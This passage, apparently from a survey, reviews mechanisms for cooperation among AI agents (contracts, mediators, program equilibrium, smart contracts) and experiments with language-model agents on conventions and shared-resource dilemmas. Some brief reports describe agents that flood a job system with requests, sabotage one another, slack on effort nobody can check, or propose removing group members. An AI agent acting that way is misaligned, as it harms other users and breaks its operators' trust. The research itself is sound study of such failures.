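The result also depends on three assumptions that are easier to satisfy in a simulation than between separate owners:

- **Full observation.** The contract has to respond to what each agent did, or at least to consequences that reveal who departed from the plan. It can't fine a defection that nobody can trace.
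- **Transferable payoff.** A payment has to cost the payer as much as it benefits the recipient. This is true by definition if the payoff is a number in a training program. If an agent's owner pays the fine and the agent is indifferent to its owner's money, the fine won't change what the agent does.
- **Guaranteed execution.** The contract changes the payoffs directly, so no agent can sign it and then refuse to pay. Outside the model, somebody has to collect.

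### Learning to use contracts

The theorem is about agents that calculate perfectly. In experiments from 2022, Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether small neural networks could learn to use contracts by trial and error. They trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games:

| Game | The dilemma | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each of n agents gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, but a defector among cooperators gets n + 1 | Charges defectors up to n |
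| Public Goods | Investments grow by 20%, but everyone shares the proceeds equally | Charges agents up to 1.2 for each unit they don't invest |
| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly if agents pick an area bare | Charges up to 10 for eating an apple with few others nearby |
| Cleanup | Cleaning the river earns nothing | Pays up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Cars block an ambulance that loses 100 for each step of delay, while they lose only 1 | Lets the ambulance pay cars to stay behind it |

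These dilemmas are severe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight agents, the group gets 64 in total if all cooperate and 8 if all defect. In Public Goods with eight agents, an agent that invests a unit gets back only 0.15 of it, so a selfish agent gains from investing only if the charge for not investing is above 0.85.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at all three group sizes. Agents that trained separately, with or without the option of giving gifts, did much worse. But in Cleanup with four or eight agents, agents with contracts fell short of the best total under standard training. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that agents early in training don't yet know how to respond to a given contract, so the proposer can't tell which contracts are good. They changed the training so that agents spent the first nine-tenths of it playing under randomly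 drawn contracts and the rest learning which ones to propose and accept.

With this change, groups with contracts did at least as well in nearly all versions of the three complex games as a single controller that chose everyone's actions. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because there was so much space that there was hardly a dilemma. The modified training also did worse than the controller in Public Goods, although standard training with contracts did not. The controller often learned badly because it had to learn about every combination of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The results therefore don't show that contracts are better than central planning.

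The agents designed very little of the contracts. The researchers wrote each type of contract by hand and left one number open. In Cleanup, for instance, they had decided that the others should compensate whoever removes waste, and the agents only had to settle the amount. The experiments support the view that a well-designed binding rule can get selfish learners out of a dilemma, but they don't show that such agents could have come up with the rule. Agents that run on language models can at least put a proposal into words, and researchers have since tested them with contracts too.

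### When each agent makes its own promises

A contract that everyone has to sign may seem more elaborate than necessary. If agents can bind themselves, perhaps each could simply promise to pay the other for cooperating. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2005, showed that this can fail even when everyone knows everything and promises are perfectly binding. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs:

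| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. A player that defects alone gets 4 but pays out 2, so it gains nothing. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium of the game that follows the promises.

The trouble is that A can do better with a different promise. While B's promise stands, suppose A promises to pay B 1.1 for each player that cooperates, including A itself. The payoffs become:

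| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A defects** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by defecting whatever B does. B can foresee this and cooperates, because it gets 0.1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3. By promising to pay for its own cooperation, A has cancelled more than half of the reward that B offered it, and has secured B's cooperation for little more than the minimum payment.

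Jackson and Wilkie's general condition depends on the payoff a player could get if it alone could make promises. In this game that payoff is just under 3, since the player can buy the other's cooperation for slightly more than 1, defect, and collect 4. Each player would need about 3 to be satisfied with mutual cooperation, but the two together get only 4 from it.

The result depends on the exact payoffs. If mutual cooperation gives 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 0, then a defector who pays the other to cooperate still ends up with just under 3. This is no better than mutual cooperation, which promises can now support. The same is true of the game in which mutual cooperation gives −1 each, where buying the other's cooperation costs slightly more than 1 and leaves the defector just below −1.

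Promises work better with three or more players. A player can commit itself to good behaviour by promising a large sum M to each of the others if it misbehaves. A single opponent could undo this by promising to pay M back. But with two opponents, the one who tried to undo it would have to pay back 2M and would receive only M. The third player doesn't even need a stake in the game, and could be an outsider that holds deposits. (If all the players but one can act together, they can undo that player's promises after all.)

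Jackson and Wilkie conclude that where private promises fail, we should expect institutions such as limits on permitted contracts, agents who hold bonds, and binding adjudication by third parties. In their model nobody can break a promise, but cooperation still fails because each player uses its promises to manipulate the other. This is a stronger case for design than the usual argument that agents will break their promises.

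Yamada (2003) found in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* that giving B a simple right to refuse A's new offer, as real contracts do, isn't enough. In the game where mutual cooperation gives 2 each, A can reject any payment from B and promise B 1.5 for cooperating while A defects. B then gets 0.5 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates, and A gets 2.5.

Cooperation does become possible if each player can make its acceptance depend on what the other has offered. B can then announce that it will accept only the agreed terms. If A changes its offer, the agreement fails and both go back to defecting. Similarly, agents using the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues accept or reject a complete package and can't add promises later. Consent thus helps when there is also a fixed procedure for giving it. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that the order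 of offers can matter too. By one measure of efficiency, players do better when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

"Efficient" in this literature means best for the players, which may be bad for others, such as their customers. Jackson and Wilkie show that two firms competing on price can keep charging the monopoly price by making binding promises to pay each other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives a similar example without payments, in which shops promise to match any competitor's price. These promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller.

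### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a third party with a published plan that acts for every agent that delegates its choice to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory, which Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, explains with a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on its behalf. With the payoffs from the original game, the result is:

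| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **A delegates** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Delegating gives A the same payoff as defecting if B cooperates or defects, and 1 more if B delegates too, so A risks nothing by delegating instead of defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by delegating alone. Tennenholtz is interested in strong equilibria, in which no group of agents can all gain by jointly changing their choices. Mutual delegation is a strong equilibrium, but mutual defection isn't, because both agents would gain by switching to delegation together.

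This arrangement requires much less than a formal contract. It works even if payoffs can't be transferred, because no payoff changes hands. The mediator in this example only has to know who has delegated, not who later defected. No agent gets to propose terms and take the whole gain. However, agents must give up control, because the scheme would collapse if an agent could delegate and then take its choice back.

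Larger groups are harder to stabilise because more combinations of agents might break away together. Ten agents can form 1,023 different groups, counting single agents. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this growth makes it difficult for learning agents to find strong equilibria. Tennenholtz reports that in symmetric games with n agents, a mediator can always achieve the best total and protect it against groups of up to k agents if k! (1 × 2 × ... × k) divides n. A mediator can therefore guard against groups of up to three when there are six agents, but with seven agents there is no general guarantee even against pairs.

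The threat that makes agents delegate can hurt those that do. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of agents that book tables at restaurants with limited room. If one agent books for itself, a punishing mediator sends all the others to the same restaurant. That agent will probably go without dinner, but so will many of those that delegated. The paper proposes a milder mediator that improves the results of delegating agents without making any of them worse off. This should be enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that delegates alone would have chosen to defect anyway.

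Tennenholtz also describes a mediator that can make credible promises of payment but can't act for anyone. Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose between a fast and a slow machine. An agent gets 6 from using the fast machine alone and 4 from using the slow one alone, and sharing a machine halves the amount. The mediator promises to pay A 10 if both choose the fast machine and B 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is then best for A whatever B does, and the slow one is best for B whatever A does, so they choose different machines and the mediator never has to pay.

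This works without payment only for outcomes that are already equilibria, as in coordination problems. Mutual cooperation in a social dilemma like the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to promise each agent more than 1 for cooperating and then actually pay both.

*AI Mediators* (2025) applies the idea to the people who build agents. An agent's performance often depends on how other owners designed the agents it competes with, so choosing its model, instructions and tools is a strategic decision. The paper argues that mediators should help with these design choices before the agents interact.

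### Programs that read one another

The last device relies on programs being able to read each other's code, and uses neither payments nor a mediator. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. For example, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

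If both players submit this program to the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate and get −1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player that deviated gets at most −2. Neither player gains by changing its program, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". The game is played only once, and cooperation does not depend on later punishment.

Tennenholtz proved more generally that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies that gives each player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can, which is −2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs can be unequal. For example, if A always cooperates and B cooperates only 75% of the time, A averages −1.5 and B averages −0.75. The players still have to settle on one of these outcomes and may disagree about which is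 best, so programs that read each other turn the dilemma into a coordination problem.

Exact matching is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that changing a single comment, which has no effect on what the program does, makes the other program defect. Two owners who have never been in touch are unlikely to write programs that match character for character.

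*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, offers a repair based on logic. Its best-known program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so it is not obvious that either will find a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate:

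1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
2. This follows from the programs' code, so it is itself provable: "if P is provable, then P."
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P.
4. There is therefore a proof of P. Both programs find it and cooperate.

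If the opponent will defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate (unless the formal system proves falsehoods), so FairBot defects too. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs. The original argument put no limit on the search for proofs, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends it to programs with limited resources.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces proof with simulation. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that action. If the opponent runs the same program, each simulation contains another, but each level has a 5% chance of being the last. The chain has 20 levels on average and always ends in cooperation, which every level above copies. An opponent that always defects gets 0 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates outright and −2 in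 the rest, for an average of −1.9, well below the −1 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

With more than two players, programs that simulate each other may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that if a program has to simulate two others, each with a probability of 95%, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. The tenth level would have about 600 simulations, and the number keeps growing. The rules of the game then need to state what happens when a program never finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting it as defecting.

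Both repairs also require programs whose code reveals how they will behave or that take little computing power to run. An agent based on a language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and it is far harder to prove anything about its behaviour than about FairBot's. A rival could in principle simulate the agent, but the owner would have to provide a complete working copy, which the rival could also use to search for ways to exploit it.

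## The view that enforced rules fail on cases nobody foresaw

Formal contracts and mediators hold agents to a plan, which does harm if the plan turns out to be wrong. Suppose one agent agrees to run a computing job for another. The results are worth 5 to the buyer, who pays 4 on delivery, and the machine time normally costs the seller 3, so each gains 1. A smart contract guarantees delivery by buying the machine time from the seller's account at whatever price the market sets. Then an outage elsewhere raises the cost to 20. The contract buys the time anyway, and the two agents together lose 15 because they have spent 20 on something worth 5.

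A different contract might let the seller break its promise and pay the buyer a penalty of 6. The seller would then cancel the job and pay. This wastes nothing, since the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses:

| | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forced delivery at a cost of 20 | 1 | −16 | −15 |
| Cancellation with a penalty of 6 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

A penalty of 6 has a milder form of the same fault. The seller will deliver at any cost up to 10, because that is cheaper than breaking its promise. If delivery costs 9, the seller still delivers, and the pair together lose 4. A penalty of 1 would work better, because it equals the gain that the buyer misses. The seller would then deliver only if the cost was below 5. Nobody would have to foresee the outage or prove that it had happened, since the seller compares the actual cost with the penalty.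 But the agents must know what delivery is worth to the buyer. If the buyer would lose 50 without the results, a penalty of 1 is far too low.

### Why contracts leave gaps

The agents could in principle avoid all this with what economists call a complete contingent contract, which sets out what each party must do and receive in every possible situation, but there are too many situations to cover. Just twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the power is on, produce more than a million combinations.

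Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons economists and lawyers give for gaps in contracts. The economist Oliver Williamson stressed in 1975 that people have limited powers of reasoning and can't think of everything. They may also decide that a clause would cost more to draft than it is worth, or find that they can't describe a situation without ambiguity. Sometimes both parties can see what has happened but neither could prove it to a court. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, has gaps. The parties surely don't mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

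People leave other gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or one of them may not mention a risk because doing so would reveal information. For instance, a seller that asks for a clause about outages suggests that its supplier is unreliable.

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of contracts with gaps, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) counts among the classical lines of contract theory. In their theory, ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in situations the contract doesn't cover, and this affects how much each party is willing to invest. Total profit is highest when the owner is the party whose decisions in those situations matter most. For example, if a machine's output depends mainly on how well the seller maintains it, the seller should own it. A smart contract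 that nobody can override gives neither party the right to decide, so the code keeps running even in situations its programmers didn't consider.

Enforcing the parts of a job that are easy to measure can also make the other parts worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of a teacher who is paid based on test scores and so spends less time on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may be better, even though it doesn't reward any specific result. An agent that earns a fee for each job it finishes has a similar reason to skip checking its results.

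### What fills the gaps in human contracts

People get by with incomplete contracts because they don't rely on the written terms alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, it will knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker paid by the box will walk around the vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases either. The worker knows that other people would consider the damage wrong, and that it could lead to a bill, a lost job or a bad reputation. Lawyers call unwritten obligations, like the one to avoid the vase, implied terms.

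Implied terms protect both sides. The employer needn't list everything in the room that might break, and the worker can assume that no court would expect them to finish the job if the employer had locked the door. Since both can roughly predict how a court or their community would fill a gap, they are more willing to sign an incomplete contract.

A fixed list of values would not give the robot the same ability. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need, it may be right to break the vase, but perhaps not if the patients hold the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that machines will instead have to predict which actions their community would punish, and count that punishment against those actions. They were writing about the rewards that designers give to robots, which they treat as a kind of contract, but the argument also applies to agreements between agents.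 Oldenburg and Tan's apple collectors, which infer a group's norms by watching its members, are a small step toward this.

Part of this argument is out of date, because an agent built on a language model has learned from human writing and would probably go around the vase without being told. But the software that enforces its contract usually has no such knowledge. If that software blocks every route except the agreed one, the agent can't go around the vase even if it knows it should.

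### Contracts that allow no breach

Legal scholars made a similar objection when smart contracts became popular. Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, argue that smart contracts can't replace contract law because the two serve different purposes. Contract remedies traditionally aim to compensate people for broken promises, not to force anyone to perform. In the delivery example, a court that made the seller cover the buyer's actual loss would in principle set the right penalty each time, whether that was 1 or 50.

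Nobody can breach a smart contract, so it leaves no room for adjudicating a breach. But people will still have grievances. The result may not be what either party intended, one of them may have agreed under duress, or the deal may be illegal. Werbach and Cornell expect the parties or the state to try to bring adjudication back in such cases.

Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, looks at what parties lose, before any dispute reaches a court, because code needs precise terms from the start. In an ordinary contract, a firm that hires a sales agent can't list everything the agent should do, so it asks for "commercially reasonable efforts" and leaves a judge to decide later what that meant. Precise terms would cost more to draft, especially in an uncertain market, and would be more likely to turn out wrong.

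Firms also value the freedom not to enforce a contract. They overlook a late delivery or change the terms by word of mouth because they want to keep doing business with each other. The threat of a lawsuit still discourages cheating. Sklaroff argues that a smart contract takes away this freedom, because it carries out its terms whether or not anyone still wants it to.

Automation doesn't have to be this rigid. In the 1970s, firms began using electronic data interchange to send each other orders and invoices that computers could process, and by the early 1990s some 15,000 firms had adopted it. Commentators reported that in forty years no contract made this way had led to a lawsuit. This may have been because precise code prevented misunderstandings or, as Sklaroff suggests, because firms already trusted the partners they set up these systems with and could easily modify the systems. Sklaroff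 also limits the criticism mainly to public blockchains. A bank that runs a private blockchain can undo transactions, though everyone else then has to trust the bank.

### A limit on what rules can achieve

A court can fill a gap only if it can find out what happened. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that self-interested agents will fall short of the best outcome under certain rules whose enforcer can't find out enough. In the paper's model, several situations can arise, each with a known probability, but the enforcer can't tell some of them apart and has to apply the same rule to those. For example, software that can't read the price of machine time must treat an outage like an ordinary day, even though it is best to deliver on an ordinary day and cancel during an outage. The paper calls a group of situations that the enforcer can't tell apart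 incontractible.

That alone doesn't prevent a good outcome. A penalty of 1 is the same rule every day, yet it leads the seller to deliver on ordinary days and cancel during an outage. The theorem needs a stronger assumption, called strict incontractibility. For every available rule, there must be some chance of a situation in which no outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium.

Let W* be the highest total payoff possible in a situation, and W the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under the rule. The "cooperation gap" is the average of W* − W over all situations. The proof that it is above zero is short:

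1. By assumption, there is some chance of a situation in which every equilibrium falls short of W*. There, W* − W is positive.
2. In every other situation W can at most equal W*, so W* − W is never negative.
3. The average of the two is therefore positive.

The gap is at least the probability of the rarest situation times the smallest amount by which any outcome can fall short. If the rarest situation has a probability of 5% and the smallest shortfall is 2, the agents lose at least 0.1 on average.

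The result is useful only where its assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in social dilemmas where an agent can defect from the best outcome without changing the evidence the enforcer sees. Any fine or reward is then the same whether or not the agent defects, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The assumption also holds if the largest fine the enforcer can impose is smaller than the gain from defecting.

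Their main example is two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can make sure that both agents contribute, but it can't check how hard they work. These payoffs fit the formula that Huang and colleagues use in their experiments:

| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A slacks** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

The total is highest, at 20, if both work hard. But each could then gain 2 by slacking, and no payment can offset this, because the enforcer would have to pay a slacker the same amount. In the best equilibrium, one agent works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 19. If they can't settle who slacks, they may end up in a worse equilibrium where each works hard only a third of the time and the total averages 16.

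Agents that care about the group can do better. Huang and colleagues model these agents as adding λ times the group's total to their own payoff. If B works hard, A values working hard at 10 + 20λ and slacking at 12 + 19λ, so A works hard when λ is above 2. If B slacks, A does better by working hard whatever λ is. Two agents with λ above 2 will therefore both work hard. If agents care only about the total, the outcome with the highest total is always an equilibrium, because nobody can raise it.

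This is compatible with Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem that contracts can achieve the highest total, because it applies to contracts that can respond to everything the agents do. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result fails if contracts can cover every situation, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

Relying on agents that care about the group has difficulties too. The agents must be able to recognise the best action even though the enforcer can't. A caring agent is also easy to exploit. If A always works hard and B is selfish, A gets 7 and B gets 12. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that instructing or training agents to care about others can help when the companies and users behind them choose to do it. However, no owner can make that choice for another. Agents also need some freedom to act on their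 concern. If a smart contract forces delivery at a cost of 20, a considerate buyer can help only if the buyer is able to cancel it.

Huang and colleagues also tested five language models on social dilemmas, telling some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. In some games the agents could agree on a contract, which another model turned into code that enforced it. In Prisoner's Dilemmas with hidden effort, selfish agents with enforced contracts reached the highest total in 39% of games. They cooperated, which the contract could check, in 82% of games, but often slacked on the hidden effort. Agents told to maximise the group's payoff reached the highest total almost every time. Without hidden effort, the two groups differed by only 16 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

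Models unsurprisingly maximise the group's payoff when told to, so the agents given neither instruction are more interesting. In the games with hidden effort, they reached the highest total payoff 9% of the time without a contract, 87% with an enforced contract, and 89% with an agreement that nobody enforced. Ordinary models therefore seem to treat an agreement as a reason to put in effort that nobody can check. The theorem doesn't cover such agents, because it assumes that agents respond only to their own payoffs.

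### When better rules are enough

The parties can repair a contract by adding conditions. In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that the parties needn't describe every possible cause of trouble if they can foresee the possible payoffs. The contract for the computing job could cancel delivery whenever it costs more than 5, whether the reason is an outage, a strike or a flood. The argument assumes, among other things, that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, which other economists have disputed.

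The enforcer also needs the true cost. If it relies on the seller's report, a seller whose cost is 4.5 will report more than 5 to avoid a loss of 0.5. Extra conditions work well if the software can read the relevant fact from a source that neither party controls, such as a public price for machine time. They can't help with something like effort, which leaves no evidence.

The parties could also renegotiate once they see what has gone wrong. Forced delivery would cost the seller 16, so the seller would pay up to 16 to cancel, and the buyer would accept anything above 1. Any such deal avoids the loss of 15. If they split the difference, the seller pays 8.5. As Hart pointed out, the outcome of this bargaining depends on the original contract. Under a contract with a penalty of 6, the seller would never have to pay more than 6, but under forced delivery the buyer can demand up to 16. A seller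 that foresees this may refuse to sign a contract that forces delivery.

Renegotiation is most promising when there are only two parties, both can see what has happened, and they have time to cancel before the code runs. If a hundred agents all have to consent, any one can hold out for a larger share. Agents may also not try to renegotiate. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, agents fished from a shared pond and could revise their contract every month. Many set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain. When an enforced contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds.

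An arbitration clause lets a third party decide cases that nobody foresaw. The legal scholar Gregory Klass notes that two businesses might sign an ordinary legal contract to govern their use of a smart contract. In a related design, the Ricardian contract, the binding agreement is in human language, the code carries it out as well as possible, and a court decides appeals based on the text. Arbitration works if money can make up for the harm and the arbitrator can collect it. If the agents are anonymous, the arbitrator may be unable to collect unless they have left a deposit. Arbitration also brings back the delay, expense and human judgement that automatic enforcement was supposed to remove, so it makes more sense for large deals than for thousands of tiny ones.

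The last reply is that a rule nobody can bend is valuable because agents abuse exceptions. Sklaroff accepts that such rules save the parties much of the cost of monitoring each other and going to court. Bushansky (2026) adds that many people expect smart contracts to make more kinds of transactions possible, which is plausible for strangers who have no other reason to trust each other.

Suppose the cost of the computing job jumps to 20 on 1% of deliveries. Under a contract without exceptions, each of these deliveries loses 15, which averages 0.15 across all deliveries. An exception for emergencies would avoid that loss, but sellers that have changed their minds might invent emergencies. Each ordinary delivery that falls through wastes a gain of 2, so the contract without exceptions is better if this happens to more than about 7.6% of ordinary deliveries. Heiner's reliability condition, applied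 to an enforcer, is that an exception for rare situations is worth having only if the enforcer can recognise them well enough.

Rigid enforcement works best where nothing unexpected can happen. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a market in which a unit of any good always costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it, so the cost of a promised delivery never jumps. Agents that could use a mediator to guarantee their trades did better in this market than agents whose contracts set a penalty of 6 for a breach, although Ng and Shen ran each version only once.

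The case for a rigid rule also depends on how bad the worst outcome can be. If the cost on those rare days were 2,000 instead of 20, forced delivery would lose the seller about 20 per delivery on average, ten times the gain from an ordinary delivery. Exceptions would then be worth having even if every seller abused them. The seller could limit its losses by giving the contract control of a fixed deposit instead of its whole account. If the contract cancels the job when the deposit can't cover the cost, and gives the buyer whatever is left, the seller can't lose more than the deposit.

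## Do AI agents form stable rules when nothing enforces them?

Theories of emergent rules suggest that agents will solve coordination problems on their own but struggle with social dilemmas. Most of the simulations behind those theories used very simple agents. Since 2024, researchers have run similar experiments on agents built on language models, which have learned habits from human writing.

### Conventions among language models

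Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested a very simple kind of coordination, a naming game played by groups of 24 agents all running the same model. At each step, two random agents each chose a "name" from a list of ten single letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points and a record of its last five games, but no information that it belonged to a group.

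Early games usually failed, but by about the fifteenth round, groups running three of the four models had settled on a single name. Groups running the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents settled in about as many rounds as groups of 24. The agents mostly followed a simple rule, much like the one Shoham and Tennenholtz studied in 1997. In a version with two names, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their name after a successful first game 99.4% of the time and switched after a failed one 97.3% of the time.

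Some names won much more often than others, although all the names earn the same. This happened even where single agents showed no preference in their first game. The difference came from how agents responded to repeated failure. When the names were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents that failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. Small asymmetries like this were enough to make whole groups favor M.

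Some of these conventions were fragile. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave the agents in each group memories of using only one name, then added agents that always used the other. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of a group must hold out like this to change everyone else's convention. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured name even when no such agents were added.

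In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that the outcome also depends on group size. They used pairs of words instead of letters. For large groups, they replaced the models with simulated agents that chose words using probabilities extracted from the models. The same word won more often as groups grew, and above a certain size it won every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

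Groups sometimes settled on a word that their members had initially disfavoured. Given the pair "her" and "his", groups running Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while groups running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. Predicting which rule a large group will adopt therefore requires testing groups, because tests on single agents can give the wrong answer.

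### When agents have to act differently

The naming game requires agents to do the same thing, which is fairly easy for copies of one model, but sharing a machine requires them to do different things. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model ten steps to collect eight balls, with no way to communicate. An agent could take a ball only if the other didn't reach for it in the same step.

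The pair never finished when the model's randomness was turned off. Both agents reached for the same ball, saw the collision, and then changed their choices in the same way. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels don't assign balls to either agent. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped somewhat, but when the agents had to divide the balls, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

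Yuan and colleagues told each agent to work out a division of labour from what both could see, and then to take the part that went with its label. Across their own tests, this raised the success rate from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%. The tie-break by task number that Kumar and colleagues observed works similarly, because it turns a visible difference between agents into an order. Those agents came up with the tie-break themselves, but they could also talk to each other.

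Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what can happen when agents find no such rule. In one experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. An agent that held back would mostly have helped the others, so this was a social dilemma as well as a failure to coordinate.

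Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on a protocol, but says that whether this works would depend on the model and its instructions. Being able to talk does not always lead agents to cooperate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents with incompatible instructions for the same software sabotaged one another.

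### Sharing a resource that can run out

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of language models in a social dilemma. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches in private, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If it takes 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80, and if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

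Piatti and colleagues tried 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, while the smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. The cooperation was easy to disrupt. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the resource's survival rate fell to 33.3%, although in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

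Many of these failures came from poor foresight. Agents did significantly better after Piatti and colleagues told them how much the group could take before the stock began to shrink. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game, running each set-up three times. Large models could sustain the fish stock whether or not they were told this limit, but smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to fish with more restraint.

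Newer models still struggle with the problem when agents can starve. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) changed the game so that each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out for good if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. Eight models played five runs each. All five agents lasted the full twelve rounds in 52.5% of runs when the lake could comfortably feed everyone, but in none when the lake shrank until it could feed only four.

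Rehm also let agents write laws as short programs, which took effect automatically if a majority voted for them. The success rate rose to 75% when fish were plentiful, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. When the lake could feed only four agents, laws made almost no difference, and the group avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs.

The agents saw removing a member as a way out. Across all the scenarios, 17% of their proposals named a member to remove, but only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then asked models to vote many times on a single removal law. It won 8% of votes when the ballot named an agent to be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the ballot named no one. Starting with a shared reserve of 100 units worked better than laws alone, raising the success rate to 27.5%, mostly through laws that distributed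 the reserve. Agents may therefore invent a rule that would save the group but fail to adopt it because someone would lose by it.

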